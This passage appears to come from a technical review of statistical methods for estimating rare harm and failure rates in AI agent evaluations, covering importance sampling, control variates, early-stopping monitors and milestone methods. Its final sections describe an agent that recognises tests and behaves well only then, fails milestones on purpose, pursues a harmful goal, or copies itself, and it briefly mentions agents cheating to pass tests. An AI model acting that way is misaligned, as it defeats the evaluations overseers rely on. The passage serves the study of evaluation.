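The paper also tests whether collecting more answers would work better. On GPQA, it compares one answer and 11 comparisons per question with 12 answers per question. The corrected estimate was closer to the full score for four of five models. This budget counts only calls to the tested model, not the solutions from other models or Gemini's predictions.

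### Simulators beside real tests

Simulating a robot or car is faster and cheaper than testing a real one, but imperfect. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simulated result as the baseline. It repeats each real test in a simulator to measure how the two results vary together, and runs many more simulations to estimate the baseline mean.

The best results came from real driving. The simulator reconstructed recorded scenes, and the metric was the distance to the nearest other vehicle. At intersections, the correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. With 138 paired tests and 781 further simulations, the variance of the estimated average fell by 82.9%. An evaluator without the simulator would have needed 807 real tests for the same precision. With that many simulations, even a perfect simulator could have removed only about 85% of the variance, so running more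 simulations would have helped more than improving the simulator.

A language-model agent is unlikely to match this, because it makes fresh random choices on each run, whereas the reconstructed drive shares most of its circumstances with the real one. Suppose an evaluator can run a perfect copy of the test environment without limit and uses a second run of the same task as the baseline. The two runs are related only through the task. If 18% of the variance lies between tasks, as in the example with the risk flag, their correlation is 0.18 and the baseline removes about 3% of the variance. Averaging many runs per task would remove more, up to 18%.

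Luo and colleagues also compared two kinds of simulation in nuPlan, a driving data set. Other road users follow fixed paths in the first kind and react to the car in the second, which takes more computation. For one measure of path error near long vehicles, the correlation between the two kinds was 0.79, and 350 reactive simulations with the correction were as informative as 715 without it. For a yes-or-no measure, whether the car came within one second of a collision at an intersection, the correlation was only about 0.43. With 565 paired simulations and 1,320 additional fixed-path ones, that correlation removes about 13% of the variance.

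When the correlation is weak, Luo and colleagues train a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario. They tested this on a four-legged robot that tries to walk at a commanded speed. The outcome was its average speed error over two seconds, with 200 paired tests and 400 further simulations:

| Baseline | Correlation with the real result | Paired tests left for the estimate | Variance removed |
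|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated error | 0.07 | 200 | 0.3% |
| Learned function | 0.62 | 150 | 5.7% |

The learned function raised the correlation almost ninefold, but training it used 50 of the 200 paired tests, and most of the benefit only offset that loss. Luo and colleagues report a similar result, a 6% reduction with 40 training tests, and say it would otherwise have required 38% more real tests. That figure appears to exclude the training tests. By their formula, a baseline with a correlation of 0.62 needs 145 paired tests to match 200 uncorrected ones. Adding the 50 training tests brings the total to 195, which saves only five tests.

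Their rule for when training pays has the same gap. It compares the shares of variance that the two baselines remove, without charging for the lost tests. Let $n$ be the number of paired tests, $m$ the number left after training, $k$ the number of further simulations, and $\rho$ and $\rho_f$ the correlations before and after training. Training pays only if

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+m}\,\rho_f^2\right) \;<\; \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

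If training had used 100 of the robot's tests to reach the same correlation of 0.62, it would still be worthwhile under the published rule, but the variance would be about 40% higher than with the raw simulator results.

Cross-fitting would avoid this loss, since every paired test then counts towards the estimate. If the cross-fitted functions were as good as the one in the experiment, the variance would fall by about 25% instead of 6%. Training on data from elsewhere also avoids the loss. In nuPlan, a function trained only on other types of driving scenario still raised the correlation, without taking any paired tests away from the estimate.

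Luo and colleagues estimate averages and say that validating a robot also requires attention to rare, severe outcomes. Research on automated vehicles comes closer to addressing those outcomes. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) estimates quantities such as crash rates. Its method first tests the vehicle in scenarios designed from prior knowledge, then fits control variates to the results. A driving scenario has too many variables to model them all, so the method uses only the critical ones. It groups scenarios by how many critical variables they have and fits a linear regression within each group.

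*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Liu, 2022) applies a similar regression to overtaking tests and reports that it made the evaluation about 30 times faster. This gain is far larger than the flag's in the shared example. Collisions while overtaking depend heavily on a few measurable quantities, but nobody has a comparably short list of predictors for whether an agent will delete someone's files. Both vehicle methods also tune the regression to the vehicle's own test results, which introduces bias. The bias should be small with a few coefficients and many tests, but it could matter if a group contained only a handful of crashes.

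### Sampling where failures are likely

The methods so far choose runs at random. In importance sampling, the evaluator runs more of the tasks on which failure seems likely, then gives each of those runs less weight to recover the original failure rate.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind used this method on two simulated agents, a racing car that sometimes hit a wall and a humanoid that sometimes fell over. The humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so training a failure predictor on its own falls would have taken more episodes than training the humanoid itself. They instead trained the predictor on earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often. It estimated the risk of failure from the starting conditions, and they ran the final agent mostly from those it rated as risky.

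For the car, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of evaluations took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it, a 34-fold reduction. The predictor helped even more with finding a single failure, which took 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

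The predictor can be badly calibrated and still work. If it overstates every risk tenfold, the evaluator runs the same mix of episodes, because only relative risk matters. This helps when the training data come from weaker agents. However, the method does require the final agent to fail in similar situations to its predecessors. If the predictor underestimates the risk of some kind of failure, the evaluator rarely runs the episodes where it would occur, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the estimate will often be too low.

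They suggest also running plain sampling as a safeguard, which at worst doubles the amount of sampling. The evaluator uses the plain estimate if it is based on at least several failures, and the predictor-based estimate otherwise. But choosing between the two estimates based on the outcomes can introduce bias. Combining them with weights fixed in advance would avoid this.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to language model answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to produce harmful ones, then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate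 a probability of around one in 10,000.

The comparison is less certain for the rarest harms because the reference estimates came from 10,000 plain samples per request. If a request leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, those samples would contain about one. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling produced no harmful answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about those requests.

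The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, or the estimate misses part of the harm. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in the original model's probabilities. The method needs access to the model's weights. It also relies on a language-model judge to decide which answers are harmful, so the judge's mistakes cause errors in the estimate.

In these experiments, rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the rate across all the ways users might ask.

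Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Their formula for conversations multiplies one factor per turn to get the weight, so the weights can become very uneven. If each step's weight has an average square of 1.05, the average square over 100 independent steps is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130. 2,000 weighted runs would then give roughly as much precision as 15 ordinary ones. For a long agent run, an evaluator would need to limit changes to a few important choices, or sample risky tasks and leave the agent unchanged.

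In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities. They search in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour and generating similar ones. They then multiply the estimated probabilities of passing each stage to estimate the probability of the final event. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers.

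Length is a matter of degree, so it can be used to measure whether the search is getting closer to its target. A yes-or-no harm indicator can't be used this way, so an evaluator would first need a graded measure of how close a run came to harm. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution built with another language model, so Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

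### Subtracting a prediction or sampling by it

An evaluator with a predictor of harm can use it either way. In the shared example, the task flag marks 3% of tasks. Subtracting it removes 18% of the variance but doesn't make harmful runs more common, so the evaluator still sees about 20 of them in 2,000 runs.

To sample by the flag, the evaluator chooses what share of the runs to spend on flagged tasks. The weight of a run is the probability of drawing its task originally, divided by the probability of drawing it now:

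$$\hat p \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{original probability of task } i}{\text{sampling probability of task } i}$$

The estimate is unbiased if every task that can lead to harm has some chance of selection. Its precision depends on how hard the evaluator leans on the flag:

| Use of the flag in 2,000 runs | Runs on flagged tasks | Expected harmful runs | Standard error (points) |
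|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Subtract it | 60 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Sample: best share of flagged tasks | 467 | 121 | 0.14 |
| Sample: half ordinary draws, half flagged tasks | 1,030 | 260 | 0.16 |
| Sample: 95% flagged tasks | 1,900 | 475 | 0.49 |

Sampling at the best share cuts the variance by 59%, more than three times the reduction from subtraction. The advantage grows as harm becomes rarer. At a harm rate of 0.1%, sampling at the best share cuts the variance by 61%, while subtraction cuts it by only 2.3%.

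The method in the last row finds the most harmful runs but gives the worst estimate. Only 100 runs fall on unflagged tasks, where a quarter of the harm occurs. In 77% of evaluations, none of those runs is harmful, and the evaluator reports a harm rate of about 0.75%. The 95% interval of roughly 0.69% to 0.81% looks precise but excludes the true rate of 1%. In the other evaluations, each harmful run on an unflagged task adds almost one percentage point to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but most individual estimates are too low and their intervals are far too narrow.

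Subtraction is safer here because the predictor does not influence which tasks the agent runs. Suppose a new agent does harm only on unflagged tasks, again at an overall rate of 1%. Subtracting the flag with its old coefficient raises the variance by about 19%, but the harmful runs are still in the data, and reviewers can see that the classifier missed them. If the evaluator had put 95% of the runs on flagged tasks, the evaluation would find only about one harmful run on average, and none about 36% of the time.

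Ordinary draws limit this danger. If a share $\lambda$ of the runs comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, and the variance of a single weighted outcome is at most

$$\frac{p}{\lambda} - p^2$$

If half the runs are drawn normally, the variance is at most about twice that of the plain average, however wrong the predictor is. In the shared example, this protection raises the standard error only from 0.14 to 0.16 points.

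Both methods need an accurate task mix. An error in the assumed share of flagged tasks causes the same bias whether the evaluator subtracts the flag as a control variate or samples by it.

The evaluator can also do both, by subtracting the baseline inside the weighted average and adding its ordinary mean back outside:

$$\hat p \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(Y_i - c\,B_i\right) \;+\; c\,\mu_B$$

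The weighted baseline has an expected value of $\mu_B$, so the two baseline terms cancel on average. Luo and colleagues point to estimators of this kind in reinforcement learning, where they are called doubly robust. Re and colleagues prove that if the evaluator multiplies the whole corrected result, including the last term, by its weight, even a perfect value function leaves some variance, because the weights still vary.

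Subtracting the flag's predictions adds little when the flag has already guided the sampling, because sampling has already accounted for most of what the flag can predict. At the best share, sampling alone removes 59% of the variance, and doing both removes 61%. If risk doesn't vary among flagged tasks or among unflagged tasks, about 96% of the remaining variance comes from chance within tasks.

Step-by-step correction reduces this within-task variance, so it combines better with task sampling. The correction averages zero within each task, and multiplying it by the task's weight doesn't change that. If it removed half of the within-task variance, the standard error would fall from 0.14 to 0.10 points, a precision that would take nearly 10,000 ordinary runs.

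Sampling also provides more harmful runs for training a learned baseline. In the shared example, the evaluator would have about 121 instead of 20, though most would come from flagged tasks. The training has to account for this, which Re and colleagues do by giving each example its importance weight. Cross-fitting is still necessary.

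## Evidence from recorded agent evaluations

Recorded runs of real agents show how well predictors distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, and runs that are going wrong from runs that are going well. The best records cover whether an agent solved its task, not whether it caused harm, so the findings apply only partly to estimating rates of harm.

### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Many researchers have trained monitors that watch an agent at work and predict whether it will fail, often with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, asked whether such monitors recognise runs that are going wrong or just tasks that are hard. To find out, they needed agents that had attempted the same task several times, and they found them in four public collections:

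| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Runs that fail | Model–task pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 | 3,591 | 80,036 | 83% | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 1 | 6,306 | 67,074 | 52% | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 | 134 | 6,834 | 58% | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 2 | 500 | 10,000 | not given | 41% and 35% |

They illustrate the problem with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would have an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC would be 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

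The full collections show the same pattern. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs behind an overall AUROC come from different tasks or different models. A predictor can therefore score very well without being able to tell two attempts at one task apart:

| What the predictor uses | Collection | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text and code repository | SWE-rebench | 0.616 | 0.500 |
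| Difficulty tier and subject area | LiveClawBench | 0.826 | 0.500 |
| The model's other runs of the task | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Other researchers' monitors were no better early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one, Automata, and matched its published AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but after one turn its AUROC within a task was 0.507. EarlyEval, released by Shi and colleagues, scored 0.49 to 0.52 within a task after one step. Classifiers that read the model's internal activations averaged about 0.51. Overall, early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. A weak signal may still exist, since the most precise test of the activations ruled out values above roughly 0.55 but not 0.53.

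Failures became easier to predict later in the run. Among the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Weaker models also failed more predictably. Among the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These models differ in more than ability, so this is only an association, but it suggests that failures of the best current agents may be hard to predict.

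Some published results are inflated because the monitor makes its prediction a quarter of the way through each run. That point depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends and tends to differ between failed and successful runs. For Automata, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns, when the monitor had seen about as much of the run. A value function that also depends on final length could bias the step-by-step correction, whose proof requires each prediction to depend only on what has happened so far.

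### What a baseline could gain

These results are encouraging for a wider population of tasks. About 70% of the variance in LiveClawBench outcomes lies between model–task pairs, and most of that comes from the tasks. With one run per task, a perfect task-level baseline would remove nearly all of this between-pair variance. The flag in the shared example removes 18%.

The predictors' squared errors provide a more direct measure of variance reduction. In LiveClawBench, predictions based on a model's other runs of the same task had an average squared error of 0.103. Because 58% of runs failed, the outcome variance was 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.243. Subtracting these predictions with a coefficient of one would therefore remove at least 58% of the variance. Predictions based only on the current run had a squared error of 0.211, which implies a reduction of about 13%. Adding them to the predictions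 from the model's other runs did not reduce the squared error.

An evaluator can't easily use an agent's own record as the baseline, because computing the baseline mean would require earlier runs of the same agent on every task in the pool. Another agent's record is more practical. The two models in Latent Programming Horizons attempted the same 500 tasks ten times each, and their solve rates per task correlated at 0.863. If 70% of the variance lay between tasks there too, one model's record would remove about 54% of the variance in single runs of the other. An evaluator who can run only a random 100 of the 500 tasks could use this approach, since the older records cover all 500 and so give the exact baseline mean. Predictions from the task text alone are much weaker, since an AUROC of 0.616 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance if the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

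On a fixed benchmark where the agent attempts every task equally often, the task-level correction does not help because it is always zero. The only variance left to reduce is between attempts at the same task. If half the attempts fail and scores are again bell-shaped, predictions from the first five turns, with an AUROC of 0.55, would explain less than 1% of this variance, and predictions from the first 20 turns, with an AUROC of 0.65, would explain about 7%. Step-by-step correction using such predictions would reduce the within-task variance by only these amounts, even if the evaluator knew every probability.

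The evaluator applies a control variate after the run is over, so it can also correct for the late steps, where more of the outcome is decided. This is an advantage over a monitor that stops failing runs, which needs an early signal. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulations, stopping runs became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

### From failure to harm

All these figures concern unsolved tasks, which are common. An agent may fail some tasks on every attempt, which creates a lot of between-task variance. Rare harm creates much less, which is why the ceiling for a task-level baseline in the earlier example was only 24%. Harm would also be harder to study with repeated attempts. If every task carried a 1% risk of harm, ten attempts at each would show both harmful and harmless outcomes on fewer than one task in ten. The labels also measure different things,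 since an agent that cheats to pass the tests may be recorded as having solved the task.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed seven language models the history of recorded agent runs and the agent's next action. They asked the models to predict whether that action, or one a few steps later, would break a safety rule. The runs involved either office-style digital work or simulated household chores. Because most actions were safe, several models had good overall accuracy despite missing many of the risky ones. Several also missed many more risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next action.

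These were general-purpose models, so a baseline learned from the agent's earlier runs might do better. Accuracy is a poor way to choose a baseline. At a harm rate of 1%, a model that always predicts safety is right 99% of the time but removes no variance, because its prediction is constant.

### Recording a prediction as the result

In EarlyEval, Shi and colleagues use predictions to save compute rather than to reduce variance. EarlyEval has two classifiers, one that predicts success and one that predicts failure, both trained on other agents' runs of the same benchmark. After each step, the classifiers take as input the agent's actions so far, the text it has received and a reference solution if there is one. When either classifier's confidence reaches a preset threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the prediction as the result.

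They tested this on more than 21,000 recorded runs, each time leaving the tested agent's runs out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped 35% of the runs, predicted the outcomes of 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of the steps. The agents' solve rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the 16 agents hardly changed. With a threshold of 75%, it saved 63% of the steps, but the solve rates changed by 4.1 points.

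The shift is a bias, and its direction depends on which mistakes are more common. A failed run recorded as a success raises the solve rate, and a successful run recorded as a failure lowers it:

$$\text{bias} = \text{share of false successes} - \text{share of false failures}$$

Multiplying the share of runs that each classifier stopped by its error rate reproduces the average shifts that Shi and colleagues report:

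| Benchmark | Stopped as successes (wrong) | Stopped as failures (wrong) | Calculated shift (points) | Reported shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.4% (6.1%) | 14.4% (3.3%) | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| TerminalBench | not used | 19.3% (10.6%) | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Toolathlon | not used | 27.6% (3.4%) | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Individual agents differed from these averages. On SWE-bench Verified, the average solve rate rose by 0.8 points, but the top three agents' rates fell by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The classifiers had learned from the other agents, most of them weaker, which may explain why they undervalued the top three. In one TerminalBench test, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points in OpenHands and 1.2 points in Claude Code, so early stopping alone changed the gap between these two agents by 3.4 points.

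For a solve rate near 50%, a shift of about one percentage point is often tolerable, because the standard error with 500 tasks is already 2.2 points. Shi and colleagues recommend their method for repeated testing during development, but advise running agents to completion for published scores.

For a harm rate of 1%, a shift of one percentage point is as large as the rate itself. The stopping rule also fails at this rate, because a well-calibrated classifier with no information about the task would start each run 99% confident that the run will be harmless. That exceeds a threshold of 95%, so the evaluator would stop every run before the agent did anything and report a harm rate of 0%, even though 99% of the predictions would be correct.

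### Letting a random tenth finish

The evaluator can remove this bias by letting some of the stopped runs continue. When the monitor wants to stop run $i$, the evaluator notes its prediction $B_i$ and draws a random number. With probability $q$, say one in ten, the run continues to its actual outcome $Y_i$. The evaluator then records

$$Z_i = B_i + \frac{R_i}{q}\,(Y_i - B_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the run continued and 0 if it stopped. With $q = 0.1$, each observed prediction error counts ten times, standing in for the nine similar runs that nobody finished. Runs that the monitor never tries to stop keep their actual outcomes.

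To see that this causes no bias, let $Y_i$ be the outcome that the run would reach if it continued. The draw doesn't depend on that outcome, so the average of $R_i/q$ is 1 and

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_i \mid Y_i, B_i] = B_i + (Y_i - B_i) = Y_i$$

The proof holds for any monitor, good or bad, as long as the evaluator randomly chooses which runs continue, rather than picking suspicious-looking ones, and the agent behaves as it would have without the check.

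The price is extra variance. If $w$ is the share of all runs that the monitor would stop with a wrong prediction, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \frac{1-q}{q}\,w$$

With $q = 0.1$, the last term is $9w$. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 34.8% of runs and was wrong on 5.0% of those, so $w$ is 0.0174. At a solve rate of 50%, the plain variance is 0.25, and the repair adds 0.157. The following figures assume one run on each of a set of randomly drawn tasks:

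| Stopped runs that continue | Steps needed | Variance, compared with full runs | Steps needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 163% | 125% |
| 25% | 81% | 121% | 97% |
| 50% | 87% | 107% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Letting a tenth continue is therefore worse than ordinary evaluation with fewer tasks. The best choice is to finish roughly half, which saves 7% of the steps instead of the original 26%, because most of the original saving depended on accepting the bias. The repair looks even worse on a fixed benchmark, because the plain estimate then has only within-task variance. If that variance is 30% of the total, the repair saves almost nothing at any setting.

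Rare harm can be a better case, because the monitor may stop runs before they use any resources. Suppose the evaluator in the shared example draws 2,000 tasks, runs the agent on the 60 flagged ones and records the other 1,940 as harmless without running them. The average estimate is then 0.75%, because the evaluator misses the quarter of the harm that occurs on unflagged tasks. If the evaluator also runs a random tenth of the unflagged tasks, for 254 runs in total, and counts each harmful run on an unflagged task as ten, the average estimate returns to 1%.

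The standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.40 percentage points, but the evaluator runs only 13% as many tasks. To restore the standard error to 0.22 points, the evaluator would need to draw about 6,550 tasks and run 832 of them, which is 42% of the number run originally. This is importance sampling in another form, and a tenth is close to the best share for this flag.

This method also has the same weakness. The 194 runs on unflagged tasks contain an average of 0.5 harmful runs. In about 61% of evaluations they contain none, so the estimate depends only on the flagged tasks. A single harmful run on an unflagged task raises the estimate by half a percentage point. The method is unbiased, but with so few runs the usual 95% interval would be very unreliable.

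### Breaking a rare success into stages

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to estimate the probability of an event they have never observed in tests, such as an agent copying itself to another computer. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison et al., 2024) proposed two methods for doing this. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) found that both methods reduce variance but add bias.

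The milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator tests each stage separately, starting the agent as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

$$\hat p = \hat p_1 \times \hat p_2 \times \cdots \times \hat p_k$$

Suppose a task has two stages, each with a 5% chance of success, so the agent completes the whole task once in 400 tries on average. With 100 full runs, the standard error is 0.50 percentage points, twice the true success rate, and the agent never succeeds in 78% of evaluations. The milestone method, with 100 runs of each stage, reduces the standard error to 0.16 points because it tests the second stage 100 times, while full runs rarely reach it.

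Højmark and colleagues prove, using an approximate formula for the variance of a product, that splitting a task this way never increases the variance. The same is true of the exact variance if the stage tests are independent. With $N$ runs of each stage, it is

$$\prod_i \left(p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}\right) - p^2$$

Expanding this expression gives a sum of positive powers of $1/N$ with nonnegative coefficients. The sum equals $p(1-p)$ at $N = 1$, so for larger $N$ it is at most $p(1-p)/N$, the variance from full runs.

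The bias comes from successes that don't follow the planned route. In the earlier permission example, an evaluator might expect harm to take two stages: the agent acts alone, with probability 0.05, and then runs the delete command, with probability 0.162. The product is 0.81%, but the true harm rate is 1%, because some harm also follows when the agent asks for permission. With 2,000 runs of each stage, the standard error is only 0.09 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.64% to 0.98% and just miss the true rate.

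Højmark and colleagues measured the bias on ten tasks, chosen because each step depended on the last. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times, using GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in order, nine of the ten true rates fell inside the milestone method's intervals. When they counted only the final answer, seven fell outside, and all ten estimates were too low.

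The second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks that an agent can't complete even in stages. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert picks the first one on the list that seems to make progress. If that continuation is ranked number $i$, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by $1/(i(i+1))$.

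This factor is at most one half, even when almost any continuation would have worked. One of the ten tasks asked the agent to double a number repeatedly and had eight milestones. Halving the estimate eight times gives 1/256, or 0.4%, which is the figure the method produced. The agent actually succeeded in 96% of its runs. The results for this task and five others were:

| Task | Correct final answer in full runs | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
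|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Calculating a volume of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Solving a gift-exchange puzzle | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Modifying and rerunning a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The expert best-of-N estimates were too low on all ten tasks and showed little relation to the true rates. Højmark and colleagues explain this as importance sampling with the wrong weights. The expert makes success more likely, so the evaluator should reduce the weight of each success by exactly as much as the expert raised its probability, but the rule $1/(i(i+1))$ doesn't measure that increase.

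An evaluator could measure the share of acceptable continuations by having the expert judge all of them. If 12 of 16 are acceptable, the evaluator picks one of the 12 at random and multiplies the run's result (1 for success, 0 for failure) by 12/16. This would give an unbiased estimate of how often the agent succeeds through steps the expert accepts. It would still miss any success that goes through a step the expert rejects, and it would take much more of the expert's time.

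Both biases make the agent look less capable than it is, which is the worse error when evaluating dangerous capabilities. The milestone bias is likely to grow on harder tasks, because an agent can usually solve them in more ways. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for better methods in the literature on rare events.

### Forty failures and what they certify

In one test by Phuong and colleagues, an agent had to implement a research paper, a task with four milestones. With either of two Gemini 1.0 models, it failed all ten unaided runs at each milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what we can infer from these 40 failures about an agent that can keep trying.

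They first work out which success rates are compatible with the record. If $p_i$ is the chance of passing milestone $i$, the probability of 40 failures is $\prod_i (1-p_i)^{10}$. At 97.5% confidence, the evaluator rules out any combination of rates that makes this less than 1/40. Among the remaining combinations, the product $p_1p_2p_3p_4$ is largest when all four rates are equal, at

$$p = 1 - 40^{-1/40} \approx 0.088$$

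The chance of passing all four steps in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. An evaluator would need about 61,000 failures in a row to establish the same bound from complete runs. The bound is this low almost entirely because it assumes that success requires four separate, independent steps.

The next question is what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, which is far easier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at individual milestones the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%:

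| After a failure, the agent | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| starts again from the beginning | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
| keeps all its progress | 10 |

The same 40 failures can thus support a budget of 185 attempts if each failure erases the agent's progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps it. The gap widens for longer campaigns. To show that an agent has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed test runs if progress is erased and about 16 million if it is kept. Software agents can often save their work, so the second case will often apply.

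These figures also depend on three assumptions that the test runs did not check. The first is that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened before. The second is that it has no other route to the goal, although Højmark and colleagues found that other routes matter even on simple tasks. The third is that success at one stage does not raise the chance of success at the next above the rate estimated from the test.

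Deliberate misbehaviour could easily violate this last assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden factor determines whether all the attempts in a campaign succeed. An agent's decision to pursue a harmful goal could be such a factor. Suppose the agent makes that decision in a share $r$ of campaigns and then passes every milestone. The probability of the whole sequence is then $r$, not $r^4$. If the agent could make the decision independently in each of the 40 test runs, 40 failures show only that $r$ is below 8.8%. The probability that the agent completes the task in four attempts could therefore be far above the certified 1%.

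If the agent behaves well only because it recognises the test, even this weaker bound no longer holds. It could fail every milestone on purpose, or avoid harm in every run, whatever it would do in real use. More clean runs would narrow the interval around its behaviour in tests but wouldn't show how it behaves in real use. A control variate can't correct for this either, because it doesn't change the expected value of the test outcomes. A baseline trained on those outcomes would have no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from.

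Rare triggers are hard to detect even when the agent is not hiding anything. If a harmful decision depends on something found in one task in 10,000, 40 runs on randomly chosen tasks have only a 0.4% chance of including it. Prepared starting points may never include it, because the people who wrote them would have had to think of the trigger.
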